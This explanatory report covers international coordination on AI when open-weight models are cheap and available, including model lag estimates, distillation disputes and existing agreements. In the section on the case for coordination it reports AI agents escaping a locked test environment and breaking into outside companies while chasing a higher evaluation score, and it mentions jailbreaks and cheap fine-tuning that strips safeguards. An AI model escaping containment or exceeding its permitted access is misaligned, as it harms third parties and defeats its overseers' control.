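# International coordination on AI when capable open models are cheap and widely available

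## What are open-weight models, and what would countries coordinate on?

Open-weight models are AI systems whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. International coordination on AI is any arrangement in which states or companies adjust their conduct on AI together, from passing on warnings to signing a binding treaty. Most proposals for coordination concern the frontier, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An agreement about the frontier needs somebody who can carry it out, and that party is much harder to identify when copies of a model are stored around the world than when the model is kept on one company's servers.

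A model's parameters, also called weights, are a very long list of numbers that determine what it produces from a given input. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes them as the result of a very resource-intensive training process. After training, the developer can publish the weights, or keep them and sell access to the model. Users can reach a closed model only through a service that its developer or a licensed provider operates, and the operator can monitor what they do with it and cut them off.

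People often call open-weight models "open source", but the label is usually wrong. Version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires that anyone be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study it, modify it and share it. The developer must also release the training code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Releasing only the weights falls well short of this definition. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), James Landay, who directs the university's institute for human-centred AI, calls the publication of weights "open distribution", because a user can run the model at home but can't see how the developer built it or what went into it.

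Moonshot AI, for example, consistently calls Kimi K3, the Chinese model at the centre of the disputes of 2026, "open weight" and never "open source", as Willison (2026) noted with approval in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. K3's licence isn't open source because it makes some companies ask permission, which the first of the four freedoms rules out. A business that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if its revenue, including that of its affiliates, passes 20 million dollars over twelve months.

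*Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024) treats openness as a spectrum and mentions staged release and structured access. In staged release, a developer restricts access to a model at first and opens it gradually. In structured access, selected outsiders get some access for a set purpose. For coordination, the weights matter more than anything else a developer might publish, because anyone who has them can use and alter the model without the data, the code or the developer's consent.

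### What changes when the weights are public

Anyone with the necessary computing power can run an open-weight model for any purpose, including cyber attacks, according to *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026). But K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes, far more than an ordinary home computer could handle. In practice most users will rent such a model from a hosting company. OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, already listed seven hosts for K3 on the day its weights came out. A host can monitor its customers and turn them away, much as the developer of a closed model can. But a customer turned away by one host can try another or, with enough money, buy the machines.

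The developer of a closed model decides what its customers may adjust, but anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new data. Özcan and colleagues stress that removing built-in safeguards this way takes little money or effort. They also cite research in which well-meaning users weakened the safeguards by accident, in ways that standard tests often missed. Access to the weights can also improve safety, because independent researchers can look for flaws and help fix them. Closed models' safeguards don't hold against everyone either. In June 2026 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, wrote that it suspects no provider can currently build a model that fully resists jailbreaks (techniques for getting round a model's safeguards). But the developer of a closed model still has the chance to notice a successful jailbreak and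 respond.

The sharpest difference between closed and open-weight models is that a developer can withdraw a closed model after release. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. Anthropic disputed the grounds for the order, arguing that the weakness behind it was narrow and that other public models could do the same things (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, which Chatham House read as a sign of volatile policy (*The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed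 signals*, 2026).

That order took two models away from every customer with one letter to one company. A similar letter to Moonshot could not withdraw K3 from everyone. Moonshot could delete the file from Hugging Face, the site where developers commonly publish their models, but not the copies that other people have made.

### The case for coordination

The original argument for international rules, that harms from AI cross borders, does not depend on open weights. In October 2026 researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. That figure is good evidence of the attacks' reach but weaker evidence of harm that the model caused, because it doesn't show what the same hackers would have managed with other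 tools. Bateman and colleagues ask for estimates of "marginal risk", which would make that comparison.

AI can also cause harm without a human hacker directing it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. So a country remains exposed to AI systems that careless developers elsewhere release or fail to contain, however strict its own rules are.

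The other part of the argument is the fear of falling behind. Tests take time, and a developer that slows down to run them may lose customers to one that doesn't. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), described this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but any company or country that slows alone risks defeat. In a petition that month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies blamed "intense competitive pressure" for the inability of any single lab to ease off. They have an interest in how the public sees their employers, but they are also best placed to know what the pressure is like.

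### A ladder of coordination

"Coordination" can mean very different requests, and people who disagree about whether it is feasible often have different ones in mind. From weakest to strongest:

1. Warning channels. Governments or developers tell one another when they discover a dangerous capability or suffer an incident. Nobody has to change what they build. Z.ai, a Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, did something in this spirit on its own in August 2026, when it alerted organisations to vulnerabilities in their systems before it published the weights of its GLM-5.3.

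2. Shared evaluation methods. The parties agree on how to measure, say, a model's ability to break into a computer network, so that a result from one country means something in another. Each party still decides for itself what to do about the result. Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard of this kind in 2025 for deciding when a developer should publish weights, so that a model one company considered too dangerous to publish, another could release with minimal evaluation.

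3. Common pre-release tests. Every developer has to check a sufficiently capable model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before offering or publishing it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for mandatory tests of open and closed models alike in the position that Anthropic published on 27 July 2026. He accepts that the tests would have to be global to be effective, which means that the Chinese Communist Party would have to agree to them. He thinks it might, at least where biological weapons are concerned, since preventing those is in China's interest too.

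4. Agreed limits on pace. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues for this, and The Indian Express, in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, sets out his order of events: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each frontier company, then common standards and limits among companies in democracies, then an attempt at global coordination. The employees' petition was more modest. Its signatories wrote, as Fortune (2026) reported, that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" for pacing, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

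5. Prohibition. The parties forbid some kind of development or release outright. China's Ministry of Commerce offered a national version in October 2026, when it proposed to ban the export of AI tools capable of attacking critical national infrastructure. One country's draft export rule isn't an international agreement, but a treaty could use similar wording.

Sharing warnings and methods requires little from a developer except candour. Common tests and more demanding forms of coordination require someone who can delay or block a release, in both China and the United States. A developer can withdraw a closed model that turns out to be dangerous after launch, but an open-weight developer has to find the problem before release because it can't withdraw published weights.

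### Two effects that pull against each other

Open-weight models may increase the need for an international agreement. If any developer anywhere can permanently release a dangerous capability, everyone's safety depends on the least careful developer, and no government can repair the damage by pressuring the companies within its reach.

Open-weight models may also make an agreement less likely, because more developers have to join before it is useful. A company that accepts delays has to worry that customers will download a rival's model instead, and a government has to worry about a rival state. Axios found the worry about rival states among American labs and policymakers, who thought that a slowdown by the United States alone would give China the lead while Chinese open-weight models were already closing the gap.

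Both effects could be real, in which case an agreement would become more valuable and harder to reach for the same reason. People may also be exaggerating one of them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers roughly six to seven months behind American ones and argues that much of their speed comes from following closely. If that is right, the United States might not need an agreement with China to regulate its own companies.

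### From DeepSeek R1 to the disputes of 2026

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its open-weight reasoning model R1 in January 2025. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The next day China's leader, Xi Jinping, told a conference in Shanghai to encourage open source but also warned about the technology's risks, The Wire China reported. On 21 July the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Chinese models had to meet the same standards as American ones. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) dates an industry letter defending open weights to 24 July and the petition on pacing to 28 July. Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July. In September Anthropic said that it had disrupted unauthorised distillation (training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model) by several Chinese developers, including Moonshot and Zhipu. Moonshot has denied that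 K3's gains came from distillation. By mid-October the United States had neither imposed a blanket ban on Chinese open-weight models nor placed their developers on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). On 19 November a Commerce Department rule took effect that covers certain overseas data centres renting large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. A week later Reuters reported that Zhipu's next flagship model was behind schedule, according to *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (VOA, 2026).

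### Open, cheap and Chinese

"Open", "cheap" and "Chinese" are separate properties, but people have often conflated them in the argument since July 2026. That is easy to do with K3, which has all three, at least if "cheap" means less expensive than the top American models. Many other models lack at least one of them.

The French company Mistral and the American company Meta both publish weights, and both signed the industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. OpenAI sells closed models but also has an open one, as Axios pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen models are among the most downloaded open-weight families in the world, but the company released the latest version of its flagship without weights in autumn 2026. Amodei's worst case is a model that a Chinese developer trains in secret and gives only to the military and security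 services, so nobody outside could download it.

Open weights don't guarantee a low price. Downloading them may cost nothing, but running a large model costs money no matter who does it. When K3's weights came out, Moonshot charged 3 dollars per million tokens of input and 15 dollars per million of output (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), and most independent hosts charged the same. Two years earlier, Bateman and colleagues had pointed out that an open-weight model that is expensive to run won't do much to broaden access. Closed developers can also cut their prices at any time.

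The distinction matters because each property raises a different worry. Publishing a model's weights makes the release irreversible, whether the developer is in Paris, California or Beijing. Low prices threaten the income of a company that spends time and money on safety. The developer's nationality determines which government can give it orders and which governments will fear its success.

A remedy for one of these problems may not address the others. Amodei makes this point about the proposal to stop American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models. Most of those likely to misuse such a model are not legitimate American businesses, he argues, and the ban would not affect a secret military system. He runs a company that sells closed models and wants tighter controls on chips for China, so he is not neutral, but this argument doesn't depend on who makes it. An international agreement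 could leave similar gaps. Mistral and Meta could keep publishing their models if the rules covered only Chinese ones, and rules limited to open weights would not apply to Alibaba's new flagship.

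## How far behind the frontier are open models, and why do they keep up?

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months in the first five months of 2026. It also estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023. The two comparisons overlap, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. Much of the difference between the two estimates comes from what Epoch counts as catching up.

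### Four months or seven

Both figures use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) into one score. GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. For the four-month figure, Epoch AI took the highest-scoring open model on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found the last date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better than that model. The time since that date is the lag for that day, and four months is the average.

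The estimated lag depends heavily on what "significantly" means. The scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times from random redraws of the benchmark results. Epoch treated the open model as having plausibly caught up with an older leader if it beat that leader in at least 5% of the redraws. This rule is generous because a model that is probably still worse can count as tied. When Epoch instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the older leader's, the lag grew to six months.

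Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, published on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6, above GPT-5 but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out in November 2025 and scores 153.5. By the strict rule, K2.6 was at least five months behind when it was released. But its uncertainty range is about 148 to 159, so under the lenient rule it may count as tied with newer models.

The Chinese comparison uses a stricter rule, counting two models as equal only if their scores are within one point. It also covers a longer and more uneven period. No Chinese model passed GPT-4 until May 2024, 14 months after its release, which raises the average lag. The longer period can't be the whole explanation, though, because Epoch found that open models lagged by an average of only three months between January 2023 and October 2025. American open models, such as Meta's, count as followers in the open-versus-closed comparison but as American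 models in the Chinese comparison. By early 2026 the strongest open models in Epoch's data were Chinese, and under the stricter rule the two lags are close, at six months and seven.

The gap in scores also suggests a lag of about seven months. On average, the best open model scored 8 points below the best closed model, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so 8 points take about seven months. For general capability, by date of public release, "six or seven months" is therefore a safer short answer than "four". Open models also trailed by about seven months on a much narrower test, reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

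Figures from the days around a launch are less reliable. When Kimi K3 launched in July, it ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 for text on Arena, a site where users compare models' answers. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead may have collapsed, although in April the US government's testing centre had put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* noted that Opus 4.8 was only 49 days older than K3, but questioned whether the benchmarks could support that conclusion. By mid-September, K3 had slipped from third to ninth on the index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, as newer American models came out (The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026)).

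Matching an older model is also weak evidence of how close an open model is to the current leader. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) found that the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the same company's index in June, matching GPT-5.4, which was only 3.4 months older. But the best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

### The lag on cyber tasks

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured the lag in cyber capabilities, where it matters a lot for safety. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, 4 to 7 months behind closed models. The institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

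The lower end comes from 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. A data analyst with little security knowledge could do some of them, while others take a specialist with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, and V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

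The upper end comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a whole attack unaided. One has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading cyber model when it came out. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and they contain no human defenders.

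AISI warns against using these results to draw conclusions about other capabilities or to project the gap into the future. The open models had caught up with closed models released in February 2026 or earlier. In April, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI had recorded, and it was unknown whether open developers could repeat them as quickly. Early evidence suggests that they have not closed the gap. In a joint British and American government test, K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but far worse than the leading American models (The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). In October, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3, by then the best open model on Epoch's cyber index, 6 to 7 months behind the frontier. That is at the top of AISI's range, but the two organizations use different tests, so their estimates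 don't reliably show a trend.

### Why the real gap may be wider

These lags all measure the time between public releases. But closed developers often withhold their strongest models for months, for safety or commercial reasons, and outsiders can't score a model they can't test. ChinaTalk cites evidence that Chinese labs tend to rush their models out, so its author adds two months to the American lead. The size of that adjustment is a personal estimate, but it is hard to dispute that counting unreleased models would lengthen the lead. Someone choosing among the models on sale can ignore this difference.

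Public benchmarks probably also make open models look closer to the frontier than they are, because a developer that knows the test questions, or at least their style, can train towards them. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and Epoch AI suspects that their developers tune more aggressively for the public tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared separate sets of public and private benchmarks and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

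Part of that factor may be an artefact of how the models are tested. People who run private benchmarks don't want to send their secret questions to a Chinese developer, so they often use an outside host, and some hosts run the models badly. The LessWrong analysis mentions this problem and describes its data as only the best that could be found with moderate effort. I trust the direction of the result more than its size.

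### How much cheaper?

AISI compared the price of each open model with that of an older closed model of similar cyber ability, because a price comparison means little if the cheaper model is also much worse. It used the prices that developers advertise.

| Open model and its closed counterpart | Cost per task that both always solve | Cost of a range run of 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 | $6.12 against $15.17 | $46 against $85 |
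| DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 | $0.28 against $12.50 | $1.19 against $85 |

GLM-5.2 costs a bit less than half as much per task as its counterpart, and V4-Pro costs about a forty-fifth as much as its own. "Cheap" can therefore mean anything from an ordinary discount to a negligible price. K3 is at the expensive end, at 40% less than Opus 4.8 according to Axios. V4-Pro, at $1.19 a run, is also less of a bargain than it seems, since it didn't get as far on the ranges as Opus 4.5. AISI ran the open models through other hosts, so what users pay may differ from the list price.

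The closed models in this comparison were four or five months older. A customer who needs a capability that only the newest closed model has can't get it from an open developer.

### Following in the leader's wake

DeepSeek claimed to have trained the model that made it famous in January 2025 for 6 million dollars, while American companies were spending tens of millions. ChinaTalk calls the advantage of following closely "drafting", after the cyclist who keeps pace with less effort by riding behind another, out of the wind. Distillation is the best known of several ways to draft.

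To distil a stronger model, a developer writes many questions or tasks, sends them to that model and stores the answers, along with the reasoning if the service shows it. It then trains its own model to produce the same text. The developer can target particular skills by choosing which prompts to send and how many, as the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) notes. The technique itself is legitimate. Companies use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and OpenAI sells tools for it. The dispute is about developers who distil a rival's model without permission.

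Copying a stronger model saves so much because its developer has already done the expensive part. American developers have no stronger model to learn from, so they rely increasingly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task repeatedly and training strengthens whatever worked. This now takes more than half of their computing resources, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A follower instead trains on the finished solutions. In one experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

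Beren (2026) disagrees in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, arguing that distilled data mostly give a model its starting point and that the big gains come afterwards, when the follower does its own reinforcement learning on tasks a computer can check. He works at Zyphra, an AI developer that also distils, so he knows the practice first-hand and has some interest in defending it. His reason for distilling is that paying human experts to write the data is slow, expensive and annoying. If he is right, a Chinese lab that lost access to Claude could still make progress by hiring experts at home, though more slowly and at greater expense.

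Followers also benefit because the compute needed to train a model to a given level of capability falls over time, as developers find better methods and data. A company that reaches that level half a year late therefore needs fewer chips, but how many fewer is very uncertain. At the high end, a LessWrong post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, suggests that the compute needed might fall sixtyfold each year. A critic replied that this result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and two versions of Grok, whose developers are widely believed to have used a great deal of compute to make up for poor efficiency. An inefficient model is easy to match with less compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that different assumptions could change some estimates in this field nearly tenfold. It adds that much of the measured gain from new algorithms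 may come from a few that work best at very large scale, which would make them less useful to a lab with few chips.

Ideas also spread between labs. Researchers gossip, change employers and work out a rival's methods from what it has published, and news that something is possible can persuade other labs to put effort into it, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes. Some ideas spread in the other direction, from Chinese labs. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* credits these labs with world-leading research, including DeepSeek's technique for making a model's attention mechanism more efficient. But ChinaTalk doubts that ingenuity prompted by a shortage of chips explains the small gap, because labs with more chips can run more experiments and so should find more of these improvements.

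Open-model developers can also keep up by buying training data later. Frontier labs pay a premium for new datasets and for the practice environments used in reinforcement learning, and sellers often offer the same products more widely, and much more cheaply, a few months later. In a hypothetical example from ChinaTalk, one of two identical labs waits and pays a tenth of the price for the same training result. This channel may deserve more attention, since Epoch thinks that most software progress might be progress in data.

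### Working through the IFP estimate

The most-cited estimate of how much distillation helps Chinese labs keep up comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington. In ChinaTalk's account, IFP finds that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting chips that Chinese labs rent abroad. Judging by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage alone should give the American labs a lead of about 13 months. IFP then estimates, partly from DeepSeek's own distillation experiments, that unauthorised distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months.

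The figures are easier to test in the form of a formula. If every doubling of the compute advantage adds the same number of months, then 16 times is four doublings, and each is worth 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months:

lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(compute ratio)

Recovering 6.5 months is then equivalent to two doublings, or four times as many chips. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. That figure is the IFP estimate in different units, so it shouldn't count as a second piece of evidence.

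The estimated effect of distillation depends heavily on the compute ratio. According to Just Security, the US Federal Reserve found in October 2025 that the United States controlled about 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14%. With that ratio of 5.3, the formula gives a lead of just under 8 months. The observed lag is 7 months, which leaves almost no gap for distillation to explain. IFP's ratio of 16 is probably better here, because it compares the labs that compete at the frontier rather than whole countries. But even halving it to 8 shortens the predicted lead by 3.25 months, which is half of the effect that IFP attributes to distillation.

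The value of a doubling is no more certain, because it comes from past experience and is fully subject to the uncertainty about falling compute needs.

The evidence on distillation is also thin. When DeepSeek distils its own model, it can see all of the model's reasoning and ask as many questions as it likes. A company using disguised accounts on a rival's service sees less of the reasoning and can ask fewer questions. It is also usually trying to improve a large model, which may have less to learn than a small one.

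The estimate fits the observed lag, since subtracting 6.5 months from 13 leaves 6.5, very close to what Epoch and others find. But the fit is a little too close, because it leaves no room for the effect of published ideas or second-hand data. ChinaTalk suspects that drafting as a whole is worth more than 6.5 months, and thinks the true American lead is about nine months once hidden models are counted. Both claims can be right only if the compute advantage is worth more than 15 months, but IFP estimates it at 13.

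These numbers support an estimate of roughly half, but a very uncertain one. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, another Washington body, gives a similar estimate. He thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) wants policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes before they lock in new restrictions.

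### The accusations of 2026

In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of trying to distill Claude through more than 16 million exchanges, using over 24,000 accounts. OpenAI and Google made similar accusations. All three American companies called it a breach of their terms of service, which Toner (2026) described to the US Senate Judiciary Committee as a contractual violation. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the exchanges, mostly about coding, and the better-known DeepSeek and Moonshot for around 3 million between them. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* reviewed the uses Anthropic described and judged the impact "very mixed", while allowing that other use may have gone untracked.

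Anthropic's September figures were much larger. It said that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, 151 million of them by Alibaba. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency also said that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from American models. Some of the growth since February may reflect better detection. The message count is also a poor measure of how much the firms benefited, since nobody outside them knows how much of the material they used in training or what it added.

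Moonshot denies that K3's gains came from distillation, and several other leading Chinese labs reject that explanation too, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai presents the campaign against distillation as a sign of American unease about China's progress, especially its open models. That may be true of American motives, but it doesn't address the figures. Hindustan Times reports that Chinese models measurably resemble American ones and sometimes introduce themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. This suggests distillation, though a model could also learn to introduce itself that way from chatbot text on the open internet.

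By contrast, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, forbade the company's AI division to distil other firms' models. One report attributed the ban to fear of the White House. According to another, which AI Under Heaven cites, he argued that copying Claude might keep closing the gap but would hardly ever let ByteDance get ahead.

### Have the countermeasures worked?

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use automatic filters to detect extraction attempts. Anthropic also charges for requests that Claude refuses, so that failed attempts cost money. It says early evidence shows a 90–99% fall in the data that distillers harvest, and that it may lose 5–7% of its revenue as a result. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

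These numbers will matter if they last, but they come from the companies that built the defences. Anthropic can't count harvesting it doesn't detect, and it expects attackers to find ways around the defences. ChinaTalk describes a grey market in China that resells access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, some of whom also sell their customers' prompts and Claude's answers as training data. Researchers have also shown that a model can learn to rebuild plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and that other models improve substantially when trained on the rebuilt reasoning.

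Coding ability is especially hard to protect from distillation. A programming assistant has to edit files and run tests on the customer's machine, so the customer sees every action even when the reasoning behind it is hidden. Someone distilling the model can keep the actions that led to working code and discard the rest.

### What would widen or close the gap

Chips may matter as much as distillation. 80,000 Hours estimates that American chips will provide about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute by the end of 2027, with rentals in foreign data centres the biggest channel. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives because sending their training data to rented servers over the internet could have taken months. The American rule of November 2026 targets such rentals. In a policy paper in May, Anthropic argued that closing the chip loopholes and stopping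 distillation might secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic would profit from such a lead, but the lower end of its estimate is close to the lead IFP calculates from compute alone.

By late November, the gap showed signs of widening. Tom's Hardware reported that it could grow to nine months, and that the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Part of that difference arose because Artificial Analysis had just added tests on which Chinese models do worse.

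Better Chinese chips would narrow the gap. DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's chips to reduce its dependence on Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes two obstacles. Export controls make it costly to produce chips in large enough numbers, and the software for them is unstable and poorly documented. A large domestic market in expert-written data, which Beren thinks China could build quickly, would replace some of what distillation supplied. The gap would also shrink if American labs slowed down while their rivals did not, although those rivals would then have less American work to build on.

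The coming year offers a rough test of the IFP estimate. If the defences against distillation hold and nothing else changes, the lag should grow from about six and a half months towards 13. If it stays where it is, distillation helped open models less than IFP estimated. But the curbs on rented chips arrived within months of the new defences, so if the lag does grow, it will be hard to tell which of the two caused it.

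## What have governments agreed so far, and what does it say about open models?

Governments have agreed to discuss AI, to study it and, in a few cases, to test models together. None of the agreements below stops developers from publishing a model's weights or requires the model to pass a test first. The only binding treaty among them is about human rights. The statement that deals most directly with open models encourages support for them, and both the United States and China signed it in July 2026.

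### Company promises in Seoul and China

At an AI summit in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments persuaded sixteen developers to sign the Seoul commitments. The companies promised to decide in advance which dangerous capabilities were unacceptable and what they would do if a model reached that point. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, as well as Meta and Mistral, which publish model weights. The promises are voluntary, so no government can punish a company for breaking one.

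Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, writes that the organisers approached Chinese companies before the summit, but only Zhipu signed there. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a separate set of AI Safety Commitments, announced by a think tank under China's industry ministry.

The two sets of promises overlap a lot. Both commit companies to red-teaming (attacking their own models to find flaws) and to being open about what the models can do. But the Chinese text has a specific line on taking appropriate safety measures for open-source projects, while the Seoul text concentrates on thresholds of danger. An open-weight developer needs both, because a threshold is useful only if the developer checks the model against it before publishing, and a duty to take "appropriate" measures doesn't specify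 when to keep the weights private.

The Chinese pledge is voluntary but may still carry some force. An industry alliance guided by the ministry led the effort, and Singer points out that a similar pledge by the same alliance around 2020 laid the groundwork for binding Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. China also tends to launch a domestic version of an idea before joining the foreign one. For example, it announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration, the statement from the first AI summit in November 2023.

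### A treaty, a testing network and two UN bodies

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It is the first binding international treaty on AI, though it binds a state only after that state ratifies it. Parties must ensure that AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They have firm duties for their own public authorities and more freedom in how they deal with private companies. The convention excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet in use. Parties answer to one another through reports and meetings, and no court can fine them.

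The convention has no separate rules for open weights. Its duties concern the effects of AI on people, so a government that used an open model to discriminate would be as much at fault as one that used a closed model. It gives developers no guidance on whether to publish their models' weights. The convention also can't do much for relations between the two leading AI powers. China took no part in negotiating it, and although the United States signed under President Joe Biden, ratification looks unlikely because President Donald Trump has since declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as VOA reported.

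The network of government testing institutes deals more directly with the problem. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members include the American and British institutes but no Chinese one. They try to agree on how to test advanced models, but no member has to act on the results. Open weights make their work easier in one respect, because an institute can run the model on its own machines without asking the developer. The network used Meta's Llama 3.1 for its first joint exercise, and in 2026 the British and American governments tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, even though China isn't a member. But they tested it as outsiders, and Moonshot didn't have to wait for the result.

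The UN General Assembly set up two bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives all member states a place to discuss it. Neither can make rules. The resolution lists open AI models as a subject for the Dialogue but takes no position on when a developer should publish weights. Shortly before the Dialogue's first session, due in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, a commentary in UN Today predicted that a binding global regime was not imminent. It said the UN needs consensus among states with competing interests, while the technology advances in months. It also said a coalition of major powers might realistically agree on risk thresholds, evaluation standards and incident reporting.

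The Dialogue includes countries that have no frontier developer of their own. Many of them depend on models built elsewhere and would lose more than the United States or China if developers stopped publishing weights.

### Asia-Pacific ministers endorse open models

China has courted these countries. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. A year later, at Shanghai's annual AI conference, China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). The partnerships show demand for what China offers, but they are not an international body with rules. The organisation itself has so far produced no known rule that binds a developer.

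Its purpose is more to spread AI than to restrain it. Chinese commentators also describe open models as a way to spread AI. East View Press' *AI for Good*, for example, presents China's large models as a contribution to a global open-source ecosystem and argues that AI shouldn't become "a game of the rich countries and the wealthy". It would be awkward for China to tell its new partners that published weights are dangerous and should be restricted, although it could still agree to restrict a few of the most capable models.

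The United States has also endorsed open models, at least formally. On 23 July 2026, ministers from the 21 economies of APEC (Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation) met in Chengdu and signed a statement backing open-source AI with "strong security assurance". They also called for respect for data protection and intellectual property rights. China's industry minister, Li Lecheng, who chaired the meeting, called the statement APEC's first on AI to secure ministerial cooperation on open source, according to The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026).

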